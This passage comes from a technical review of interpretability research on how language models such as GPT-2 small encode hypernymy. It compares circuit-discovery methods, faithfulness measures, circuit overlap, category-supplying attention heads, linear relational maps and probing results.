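This makes it hard to compare results between studies. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that handle whether a noun refers to something living, also uses EAP-IG and requires 85% faithfulness, but it measures faithfulness differently. It averages the percentages for individual prompt pairs, whereas the hypernymy figure is calculated from average scores. It also runs the *corrupted* prompt and patches the circuit's edges with clean values. Miller and colleagues point out that patching in this direction can also let clean information flow through edges outside the circuit.

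An average can also hide failures on particular prompts. For IOI, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers are likely when the full model barely distinguishes the two answers, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A hypernymy circuit could average 85% by exaggerating the model's preference for some categories and failing on others.

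Which circuit is correct also depends partly on the choice of replacement values. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its edges carries only information about the positions of the tokens. The circuit doesn't need this edge if its value is patched from another prompt, because the positions are the same, but does need it if the value is set to zero, which destroys the information. Three circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on such models, but all three succeeded perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the search.

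### Hypernymy reruns since 2024

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, reran all six original tasks, including hypernymy, with a new scoring method. They argue that EAP-IG wastes some of its five points. For an edge they examined in the IOI task, the slope was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path between the two prompts, so measurements there added little information. EAP-GP builds its path step by step, each time moving in the direction that brings the model's output closest to the corrupted output.

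In the toy case this method couldn't take a first step, because the slope at *a* = 2 is exactly zero and gives no direction. An exactly zero slope is rare in a real network, and EAP-GP makes every step the same length however small the slope is. EAP-GP takes almost five times as long to run as EAP-IG.

The table shows the faithfulness of the hypernymy circuits that Zhang and colleagues found. The edge counts follow from the percentages and the size of each model.

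| Model | Share of edges kept | Approximate number of edges | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.0% | 325 | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-2 small | 1.9% | 620 | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-2 small | 2.5% | 810 | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.0% | 4,700 | 56% | 66% | 77% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.0% | 44,700 | 83% | 86% | 91% |

In GPT-2 small, no method comes near 85% with 1–2% of the edges. With 2.5% of the edges, all three methods do worse on hypernymy than on any of the other five tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hypernymy requires several steps of reasoning, whereas a task like guessing a pronoun from a stereotyped profession relies on direct associations. They don't test this. A simpler possibility is that gems, vehicles and relatives each depend on partly different edges, so a circuit for the whole dataset has to contain all of them, even if the circuit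 for each category is small. Searching for a separate circuit for each category would help distinguish these explanations.

In GPT-2 XL, even EAP-IG passes the 85% threshold with 2% of the edges, which is more encouraging than the 2024 description of the hypernymy circuit as especially hard to find. But that 2% is 44,700 edges, more than GPT-2 small has in total, so the circuit is small only relative to the model and would be much harder to interpret.

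The paper lists the full model's clean and corrupted scores for hypernymy as 23.43 and −3.482, which are impossible values for a difference between probabilities. If they are percentages, they correspond to about 0.23 and −0.03, which are close to the 2024 values but not the same, so the items or the filter may have changed. The paper also gives EAP-IG's faithfulness on another task as 97.6% in one table and 99.45% in another, for the same model and circuit size. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but EAP-GP's lead of about 12 points on hypernymy in GPT-2 small is too large to dismiss because of these discrepancies.

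Hanna and colleagues also searched for hypernymy circuits in the larger models of their 2025 study, mainly to compare different linguistic abilities.

### Newer methods that skip hypernymy

Most of the other recent work improves the general method and tests it on different tasks. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the slope with coefficients from a technique that passes the model's output backwards and divides it among the components that contributed to it. The technique reduces noise by treating some quantities, such as attention weights, as fixed. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, the correlation with real patching effects was 0.006 for the older gradient estimates and 0.956 for the new ones. If an MLP turns "rose" into "flower", an improvement like this could change which parts of the hypernymy circuit researchers find.

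*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for how the slope changes and tests it on a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. In GPT-2, the corrected method recovered 83% of the five most important attention heads, versus 73% for integrated gradients and 70% for the uncorrected estimate. In a Pythia model, it did no better than integrated gradients.

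Gradient estimates may not be accurate enough to find circuits for some behaviours. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close nested parentheses, reports that EAP and similar methods produced no reasonably faithful circuits in early trials. The study used real patching instead, and reduced the computation by searching only among attention heads and leaving every MLP in the circuit. This approach would be less suitable for hypernymy, because it could not show which MLPs help to supply the category.

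Researchers now choose test tasks partly because earlier work has studied them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for running several circuit-finding methods side by side, validates its methods on IOI because earlier work has described that circuit head by head. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses IOI and the task about years for a similar reason. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses both tasks and a test of gender bias. Khadka covers 19 behaviours, and the closest to hypernymy is naming a country's capital. Hypernymy would be a harder test than most of these, since existing methods still disagree widely about it.

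*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to make circuits less dependent on the choice of corrupted prompt. It finds important components by comparing gradients across five paraphrases of each prompt and keeping what the paraphrases have in common. On its tasks in GPT-2 small, this method ranks attention heads about as well as EAP-IG does, although the paper still uses corrupted prompts to evaluate the ranking.

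Hypernymy would suit this approach, since "diamonds, and other", "diamonds and similar" and "diamonds or other" should all be followed by the same plural category. Components that matter for all of these wordings are more likely to handle the relation itself than the phrase "and other". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that wording matters. An IOI circuit that EAP found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. However, because the circuit failed even on the sentences used to find it, this is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would work on other wordings. A fairer test for hypernymy would start with the fully faithful circuit from 2024.

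## What does the hypernymy circuit do?

The hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small is a set of connections that is enough to make the model prefer "gems" to "vehicles" after "diamonds, and other". Identifying these connections doesn't explain how the model gets from "diamonds" to "gems". Hanna and colleagues used hypernymy to compare circuit-finding methods and did not work out what the circuit's individual heads and MLPs do. Nobody else seems to have published a head-by-head account.

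Researchers have such an account of the IOI circuit. Some heads signal that "John" has appeared twice, and others, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. An equivalent account of hypernymy would identify the components that turn "diamonds" into "gems" and show whether they do this at the position of "diamonds" or at the end of the prompt. The evidence so far is less direct and comes from comparing the hypernymy circuit with circuits for other tasks, and from studies of single heads, mostly in other models.

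### How to compare two circuits

If a model handles two tasks in the same way, their circuits should have parts in common. Researchers often measure this with intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The parts can be nodes or edges. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't show that a large circuit contains most of a small one. Recall can, because it divides by the size of one circuit only. The recall of circuit *A* on circuit *B* is the share of *B*'s parts that *A* also contains:

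$$\text{recall of } A \text{ on } B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Suppose *A* has 10 nodes and 40 edges, *B* has 6 nodes and 10 edges, and they share 5 nodes and 6 edges. The node IoU is 5/11, or 0.45, and the edge IoU is 6/44, or 0.14. *A* contains 60% of *B*'s edges, but *B* contains only 15% of *A*'s. Because *A* has so many more edges than *B*, the edge IoU would be only 10/40, or 0.25, even if *A* contained every edge of *B*.

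A circuit that shares most of its nodes with a working circuit may still not work. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measure cross-task faithfulness. They run circuit *A* on *B*'s task, with corrupted values on every edge outside *A*, and measure how much of the model's performance on that task remains. They then divide this share by the share that circuit *B* preserves. If *A* preserves 54% and *B* preserves 90%, the cross-task faithfulness of *A* is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6.

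### Hypernymy and capitals in GPT-2 small

The main clue to what the hypernymy circuit does is its similarity to the circuits for two tasks about capitals. In Capital-Country, the model must complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. Country-Capital reverses this with prompts like "Albania, whose capital". For each task, Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit they found that was at least 85% faithful.

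The Hypernymy and Capital-Country circuits have a node IoU of 0.58. This is almost as high as the IoU between variants of a single task, producing a number larger than one in the prompt, which is 0.6 or above. However, every pair of tasks in the study has an IoU of at least about 0.25, even unrelated ones. GPT-2 small has only 156 nodes (attention heads and MLPs), so large circuits are bound to overlap. A circuit of 120 nodes and another of 70 picked at random would share about 54, for an IoU of 0.4.

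The results for edges are different. Most pairs of tasks have an edge IoU between 0.05 and 0.15, and closely related tasks, including the two about capitals, reach about 0.4. Hypernymy's edge IoU with either capital task is far below 0.4. The sizes of the circuits make it hard to tell whether the same components are connected differently in hypernymy and Country-Capital. The Country-Capital circuit has 300 edges, and the search for a faithful hypernymy circuit had to go beyond 1,000. Even if the hypernymy circuit contained all 300, the edge IoU could be no higher than about 0.3.

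The hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on the Capital-Country task, while the Capital-Country circuit reaches only 0.2 on hypernymy. The two circuits have a node overlap (IoU) of 0.58, and Hanna and colleagues use this pair to argue that moderate overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits do the same job. Node IoU and cross-task faithfulness have a correlation of 0.86 over all pairs of tasks, but faithfulness is easier to predict for pairs with very high or very low overlap.

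The figures of 0.61 and 0.2 are also on different scales, since the first measures logit difference and the second measures probability difference. The full model's average logit difference on Capital-Country is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. A circuit that preserves 61% of that range scores about 1.1, which makes "Albania" roughly three times as likely as "Brazil", compared with about 450 times as likely in the full model. Because the 0.61 is relative to a circuit that may be only 85% faithful, the true score could be close to zero. In the other direction, 20% of the range for hypernymy is a probability difference of about −0.01. In both cases, the borrowed circuit leaves the model with no strong preference for either answer. The asymmetry is probably real, but the two percentages exaggerate it.

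### A shared step or a large circuit

Hanna and colleagues suggest that hypernymy and Capital-Country overlap because both tasks require the model to retrieve a property of a word, its category in hypernymy and its country in Capital-Country. They also point out that the hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, so it may work on other tasks simply because it contains more of the model.

The hypernymy circuit's results on unrelated tasks support the second explanation. It is moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and on the gender-stereotype task, where the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". Most other circuits score near zero outside their own task and its variants.

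But these two tasks could also be examples of retrieving a property of a word. To choose between "are" and "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", the model has to carry forward the fact that "keys" is plural. To choose a pronoun, it has to carry forward the gender it associates with "nurse". In all four tasks, information about a noun has to move from early in the prompt to the last position. A circuit that moves category information might also move information about grammatical number.

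The number tasks are better evidence against size alone as the explanation. The hypernymy circuit contains a large share of the nodes and edges in the number-task circuits, but its faithfulness on those tasks is much lower than this high recall would suggest. Containing much of another task's circuit is therefore not enough for high faithfulness. Hypernymy and capitals probably share something more specific in the model, although these results don't show what it is.

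A fairer comparison would use circuits of equal size. Researchers could extend the Capital-Country circuit until it has as many edges as the hypernymy circuit, then test it on hypernymy again. If its score rose from 0.2 to around 0.6, size would explain most of the asymmetry. They could also remove the shared edges from the hypernymy circuit and measure whether this hurts performance on the capital task more than removing the same number of other edges.

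### Heads that supply the category

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a head-level account, but for a more complicated task and a much larger model, Vicuna-33B, a chat model with 60 layers of 52 heads each. A typical prompt is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", and the answer is "animal". The model has to find the thing that belongs to Mary and then name its category. In other versions, it has to name the country of a city or the use of an object.

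Ni and colleagues traced the answer back through the model with gradient estimates like those in EAP-IG. They found that "predicting heads" at the last position attend to the relevant word (e.g. "car") and output the answer ("vehicle"). Heads in earlier layers help direct the predicting heads to that word. The table gives each head's layer and number within the layer.

| What the heads do | Category of a thing | Country of a city | Use of a thing |
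|---|---|---|---|
| Output the answer | 24.6, 28.8, 35.8 | 26.23 | 25.2 |
| Help direct those heads to the right word | 18.13, 19.28, 23.9 | 18.13, 23.9 | 18.1, 18.13, 19.28 |
| Carry information from a worked example in the prompt | 15.4, 16.10 | 11.1, 12.18, 16.10 | 15.4, 16.10 |

Naming a category and naming a country therefore share several heads, but not the heads that output the answer. If GPT-2 small works similarly, hypernymy and Capital-Country could share the step that finds the relevant word and differ in the step that retrieves its property. That would fit their moderate overlap, but it differs slightly from what Hanna and colleagues proposed.

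These results may not fully apply to GPT-2 small. Finding the right word is harder in Vicuna's task, where the prompt mentions several people and things, than in "diamonds, and other", which contains only one candidate. Ni and colleagues also began their prompts with a list of possible answers, so the predicting heads may have helped the model pick "vehicle" from the list instead of retrieving it from memory. They tested several types of heads by forcing them to attend to particular words, but left out the predicting heads because these vary from task to task. The evidence for what the predicting heads do therefore comes from gradient estimates and attention patterns.

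Another approach is to look for category heads in the model's parameters without running any prompts. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use the matrix $W_{VO}$, which turns the vector a head reads into the vector it writes. Multiplying it by the model's input embeddings *E* and its output matrix *U* gives a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

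$$M = E \, W_{VO} \, U$$

The row for "rose" shows how strongly the head would promote each token if it attended only to "rose". Elhelo and Geva used lists of word pairs for 20 relations, including one from objects to their superclasses (hypernymy). A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word's value is among the highest in the first word's row (the top 10 for most models). A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%.

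These scores predict fairly well what the heads do when the model runs. For superclasses in Llama-3.1 8B, their correlation with the heads' actual outputs is 0.73 or 0.74, depending on the setup. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads from Pythia 12B by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy on superclasses fell from 0.78 to 0.39, compared with 0.68 when they removed the same number of other heads at random. Removing the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on control tasks, which used other relations, only from 0.90 to 0.87. This is the best direct evidence that some heads turn a word into its category rather than copy a category that an earlier component has already computed.

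These heads aren't the whole mechanism, since half of the accuracy remained without them. For countries and their capitals, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 0.97 to zero, while removing random heads left it at 0.95. One explanation is that MLPs help supply categories. They might add "flower" at the position of "rose", and a head that scores poorly on the raw word could then carry the result forward. The method would miss such a head because it multiplies the head's matrix by the original embedding of "rose", not the richer vector the head receives in the middle of the network.

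Elhelo and Geva also found that many heads implement several relations. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads they could classify handled more than one broad type of relation, such as knowledge and translation, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B, so heads in small models may be less specialized. In GPT-2 small, the same head could supply "gems" for "diamonds" and "Albania" for "Tirana", using different parts of its matrix. Such a head would count as a shared node even though it did a different job in each task.

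### Heads for antonyms and related words

Antonym heads are a clearer example of heads that specialize in a word relation. Their matrices map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". In informal tests with 54 antonym pairs, such heads appeared in 11 of 13 models ranging from 70 million to 3 billion parameters. In the best head in Pythia-1B, the listed antonym had the highest value among all 108 words a little over 60% of the time. Some misses were also reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". Elhelo and Geva's results agree. Their antonym scores correlate with the outputs of heads in Llama-3.1 8B at 0.86 to 0.90, which is higher than for superclasses.

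The matrices of these heads also suggest how they work. Suppose a matrix *M* turns the vector *h* for "hot" into the vector *c* for "cold", and the reverse. Then

$$M(h - c) = c - h = -(h - c)$$

The matrix reverses the direction that separates "hot" from "cold", so this direction is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of −1. In most of the antonym heads, the largest eigenvalues are negative, with a magnitude of about 1. However, an attempt to isolate and manipulate these directions was inconclusive.

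A hypernym head couldn't work by simply reversing directions. Applying an antonym matrix twice to "hot" gives "hot" again, but applying a hypernym matrix twice to "rose" should give "plant". A matrix can do this with a different structure, but a search for reversed directions wouldn't find it.

In the two smallest Pythia models, the heads that scored best in the antonym search promote any word from the same category, including synonyms. These heads respond to category membership without promoting the category's name. A head that links "diamonds" with "rubies" could help continue a list of gems, but it wouldn't supply the word "gems".

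GPT-2 small has a head, L1H5, whose attention depends on similar information. It is head 5 in layer 1, which is the second layer because the count starts at zero. It attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "blue" and "green", but not from a word to itself or to another copy of the same word. If the prompt contains no other word from the category, the head attends to the first token. This pattern depends on the token embeddings and the first MLP, and it hardly changes when information about word positions is removed.

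To attend to similar words but not identical ones, the head needs a score that doesn't simply increase with similarity. Attention scores come from multiplying the vectors for two words by a matrix. For the score of a word with itself, only the symmetric part of that matrix matters, and the score is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \,(p_i \cdot x)^2$$

where *x* is the word's vector and $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower the score. L1H5 has 33 negative eigenvalues out of 64. Shrinking them makes words attend to themselves more, which supports this explanation.

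GPT-2 small represents category membership as early as its second layer, where head L1H5 links members of the same category with each other. The prompt "diamonds, and other" contains only one gem, so L1H5 would probably attend to the first token and is unlikely to find the hypernym. It isn't clear whether the hypernymy circuit includes this head.

Attention between a word and its category can also be misleading evidence. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) measured attention in BERT for sentences that contain both a word and its hypernym, and found it was lower overall than in two sets of control sentences. The paper suggests that high attention may be a response to an unexpected combination of words. A head that attends strongly from "flower" to "rose" therefore may not represent their relation.

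### One linear map per relation

Even without knowing the role of each component, researchers can ask whether the model's overall computation is simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map can replace everything that happens between the middle of the network and the answer. They took the vector **s** at the subject's last token in a middle layer and approximated the final vector, from which the model reads its answer, as

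$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W \mathbf{s} + b$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. *W* is a matrix of slopes, which shows how the final vector changes when **s** changes slightly, and *b* is a constant vector. Hernandez and colleagues calculated both from the model and averaged them over eight examples of the relation. The factor *β* is a correction, because the map tends to underestimate the size of the changes. For hypernymy, one matrix would have to take "rose" to "flower", "diamond" to "gem" and "car" to "vehicle".

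One of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, goes from objects to their superclasses. For almost half of the relations, a linear map gave the same first token as the full model for over 60% of new subjects. The map failed almost completely for some others. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested matched the model on more than 6% of them.

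The maps worked much worse on the subject's original embedding than on its middle-layer vector. This suggests that early layers add facts about a subject at its own position and that later layers read out the one the prompt asks for. If this applies to hypernymy, part of the computation happens at the position of "rose", before any head carries information to the end of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the maps in reverse to find changes to a subject's vector that would make the model give a different answer. These edits often succeeded, so for many relations the map captures something the model uses.

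A good linear map for superclasses still wouldn't show that the model has a general "is a type of" operation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) built a similar map from prompts that didn't mention any relation. This map ranked the model's answers highly for the same relations that the relation-specific maps captured well. The paper's preferred explanation is salience, meaning how readily the subject evokes the answer. "Rose" may evoke "flower" whatever the prompt is, and a linear map could then recover "flower" from the vector for "rose" without representing hypernymy.

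Repeated answers can also inflate the scores. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which applies the same test to newer models, warns that the map and the model may agree only because both give the same default answer. This is a particular risk for hypernymy because many words share a category. If most of the words in a test named animals, a map that always produced "animal" would look accurate.

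### One task, several mechanisms

These comparisons treat hypernymy as a single mechanism, but the model may use different mechanisms for different categories in the dataset, which range from gems to vehicles. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a standard circuit search wouldn't reveal these differences, because it can combine several mechanisms into one circuit that still passes the faithfulness test.

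The paper demonstrates the problem by deliberately mixing tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task that involves remembering which object is in which box. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both earlier circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The mixed circuit was therefore mostly a combination of the other two, but this could not be inferred from its faithfulness.

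Transfer can also be one-way between versions of the same task. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as the wording or the number of people mentioned, then tested each variant's circuit on comparable variants. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One-way transfer was the most common result, so the asymmetry between hypernymy and Capital-Country isn't unusual. Such an asymmetry can mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

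The proposed solution is to group similar prompts and then search for a separate circuit for each group. In the version the researchers tested, they score every edge separately for each prompt and keep the edges that account for 99% of the total. They then compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and group the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.

In GPT-2 small, this method separated a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. It was less reliable within tasks. Of the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, four showed a clear split, with different circuits working on different variants, while random grouping produced a split in two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only large differences.

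The paper doesn't test hypernymy, but if each category depends partly on its own edges, averaging the scores over all categories would make the circuit larger. Suppose the dataset has 20 equally common categories, and one edge changes the score by 0.10 for gems and has no effect on the rest. Its average score is 0.005, so it ranks below an edge that changes the score by 0.01 for every category. The search would have to add many edges with small general effects before it reached the edges that matter most for gems. The hypernymy circuit's 0.61 on Capital-Country could then come from a part that only some of the categories use.

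The hypernymy prompts already come with category labels, so researchers could test this without clustering first. They could find a circuit for gems and run it on vehicles, then do the reverse. If both circuits transferred, the model would probably be using a common procedure. If neither did, "the hypernymy circuit" would be a collection of smaller ones. The main obstacle is the amount of data. The study of task variants used 600 prompts to find each circuit, while the filtered hypernymy set has only 198 across all categories.

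When researchers pair a prompt about "diamonds" with a corrupted prompt about "cars", the edge scores reflect what distinguishes gems from vehicles, so an edge that carries information about vehicles can score highly on a prompt about gems. If every gem were paired with a vehicle, the circuit for gems would partly be a circuit for vehicles, and it might transfer for that reason alone. Pairing each item with members of several other categories and averaging the scores would reduce this problem.

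## How are hypernymy and other word relations encoded in activations?

Finding a hypernymy circuit doesn't show whether a model's activations distinguish hypernymy from other relations between words. Researchers usually test this by running the model on many word pairs and training a probe to predict each pair's relation from the activations.

Diera and Scherp probed the activations of three models of different sizes (Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B) for hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy. They then altered the activations to see what the probe depends on, and concluded that models encode hypernymy redundantly, across many features, and hyponymy more compactly.

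### What a probe can read

Diera and Scherp put each of 5,000 WordNet pairs into three neutral sentences, such as "The word dog relates to animal", giving 15,000 sentences. The sentences don't name the relation, so the probe has to rely on what the model computes from the two words. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest, with no word in both sets, even in a different grammatical form.

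At every layer, they saved the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. They averaged each over the tokens in the sentence to get a vector *h*. The probe gives each relation *r* the score $w_r \cdot h + b_r$ and picks the relation with the highest score. Training changes only the weights $w_r$ and constants $b_r$, not the language model. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer and, for Llama, the average over all layers.

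| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | Llama 3.1 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Diera and Scherp describe the order of difficulty as stable, with antonymy easiest, then hyponymy, hypernymy and synonymy. The first two places are secure, but the order of hypernymy and synonymy is uncertain. In Llama, hypernymy leads synonymy by only 0.01 at the best layer and trails it by 0.06 on average. The paper gives a margin of error of about 0.03 for these figures, which is roughly what 600 independent test sentences would produce. But the test uses only about 200 pairs per relation, with three sentences for each pair, so the sentences aren't independent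 and the real margin could be as large as 0.06.

Antonymy may be easy to detect partly for reasons that have little to do with meaning. WordNet gives hypernyms to nouns and verbs but not to adjectives, so a probe can rule out hypernymy and hyponymy by detecting that both words are adjectives. Pairs like "possible" and "impossible" also share most of their spelling, and the filters on the word list would not remove them.

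The probes detect information that cosine similarity misses. Diera and Scherp found that the cosine similarity between two words' vectors, which depends on the angle between them, was almost the same for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama. The probes must therefore use fairly small differences between vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

### Where the signal is

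No layer stands out as where the models encode these relations. Accuracy at the best layer is only 0.02 to 0.09 above the average over all layers, and the best layer varies between relations and models with no clear pattern. The confidence intervals for the best layer's position are also wide.

Diera and Scherp say that most of the signal sits in the middle layers, based partly on its center of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

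$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_l l \, a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

Here $a_l$ is the accuracy at layer *l*. On a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, the center of mass is close to 0.5 for every relation. But it would also be 0.5 if the probe were equally accurate at every layer, and only about 0.52 if accuracy rose steadily from 0.6 at the first layer to 0.8 at the last. The results are therefore consistent with either a signal concentrated in the middle layers or one spread across all layers.

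Comparing the components is only slightly more informative. The residual stream usually gives the best accuracy, as expected, since it contains the sum of everything the model has computed so far. In Llama, MLP outputs give somewhat better accuracy than attention outputs, while in the two smaller models they are mostly about equal. The Llama result is compatible with MLPs helping to supply categories, but the information in an MLP's output could have come from an earlier attention head.

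### A relation or a type of word?

A classifier can tell hypernym pairs from other pairs without learning the relation. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) showed this for older models that gave each word one fixed vector. Classifiers trained on pairs such as "cat" and "animal" mostly recognised typical hypernyms, such as "animal", whatever the other word was, even though they had seemed to recognise hypernymy and similar relations.

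Part of the problem was memorization. If "animal" is usually the right category in the training pairs, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that contains it. Levy and colleagues prevented this by using training and test sets with no words in common. They then hid the more specific word in each pair and measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of true pairs it finds with the share of the pairs it accepts that are true. In four of five datasets, the score was within 5 points of the best method that used both words.

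They also tested mismatched pairs, such as banana and animal, and the classifiers accepted these at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true pairs. A classifier that recognised 80% of the true pairs would therefore also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. The most useful clues to a category word included "other" before it and "such" or "including" after it, all from the patterns Hearst described. Because people write "and other animals", the vector for "animal" marks it as a category even when no particular animal is mentioned.

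The mathematics makes this failure hard to avoid. A linear classifier that reads the two word vectors side by side computes a score of the form

$$s(x, y) = a \cdot x + b \cdot y + c$$

and accepts the pair if the score is positive. No term depends on how *x* and *y* fit together, so exchanging the categories of two pairs leaves the total score unchanged:

$$s(\text{banana}, \text{fruit}) + s(\text{dog}, \text{animal}) = s(\text{banana}, \text{animal}) + s(\text{dog}, \text{fruit})$$

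If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one of the mismatched pairs must also have a positive score, no matter how much training data is used.

A transformer could avoid the problem, because it computes the vector for "animal" after processing "dog" in the same sentence. That vector can contain information about how the two words are related, which a linear probe could read. But Diera and Scherp don't report a test with mismatched pairs. Their unrelated pairs are random, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether one word is much more general than the other. Keeping the training and test words separate doesn't rule this out, since Levy and colleagues found the effect under the same restriction. Pairing each test word with another word's category would be an easy way to check.

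*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) used harder negative examples with BERT. The wrong hypernyms came from the same broad area as the right ones, so a probe could not find the answer from generality or rough similarity in topic. In one test, the hypernyms had appeared in the probe's training data, and in another, both words were new. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as accuracy above 0.90 when one of the words was familiar and below 0.60 when neither was, with 0.50 expected from guessing.

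The gap suggests that the probe learned individual categories. From enough examples, it can learn what the vectors of birds have in common and then recognise a new bird. These shared features carry information about the category, but they don't help with a category the probe wasn't trained on, whereas a general code for "is a type of" would.

BERT's own answers were also inconsistent. Ravichander and colleagues asked it to complete 576 sentences like "A robin is a" by choosing among nine categories. It was right 68% of the time in the singular and 44% in the plural, and it answered both forms of the same question correctly only 37% of the time. For cars, it chose "vehicle" in the singular and "trees" in the plural. When the prompt contained only the noun and a blank, BERT still chose the right plural category 40% of the time, so most of its success on the plural sentences could come from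 association alone.

### Hypernymy in attention patterns

*Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* addresses the mismatch problem more directly. The researchers took pairs such as raven and animal from a collection of associations people gave for everyday concepts. They built two sets of false pairs, one replacing the category with an equally general word (raven and person) and the other replacing it with something similar to the first item (raven and crow). They put all the pairs into five sentence patterns, such as "I like ravens and other animals", which gave 3,425 sentences per set.

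For each sentence, they recorded the attention between the two words in each of BERT's 144 heads (12 layers of 12 heads). They call the model BERT-large, but this is the layout of the smaller BERT-base. Using only these 144 numbers, a linear classifier distinguished true pairs from false pairs with equally general category words with an accuracy of 0.88, and from pairs of similar words with an accuracy of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.50. Neither the generality of the category word nor the similarity of the two words can easily explain both results.

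Another explanation is that the classifier separates sensible sentences from absurd ones. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that the classifier also separates the two sets of false pairs from each other, with an accuracy of 0.85, although "ravens and other people" is about as odd as "ravens and other crows". This shows that the attention patterns reflect more than oddness. But neither set of false pairs contains hypernyms, so the classifier must be separating them by a difference other than hypernymy, and the same difference could help it recognise the true pairs.

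One possible explanation is the choice of words. "Animals" occurs in many true sentences and "people" in many false ones, and the model may attend to each word differently. The paper doesn't describe a split that keeps the test words out of the training data. A stricter test would use the same category words in both sets. The true sentences would call ravens birds and cars vehicles, and the false ones would call ravens vehicles and cars birds. The classifier would then have to rely on how the words are paired.

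### Reversing the words

Hypernymy has a direction, so a model that represents it should distinguish "dog, animal" from "animal, dog". Diera and Scherp tested this by reversing the test pairs and swapping the labels, so a hypernymy pair became a hyponymy pair. Unrelated pairs served as a control because reversal doesn't change their label. The table gives the accuracies before and after reversal.

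| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

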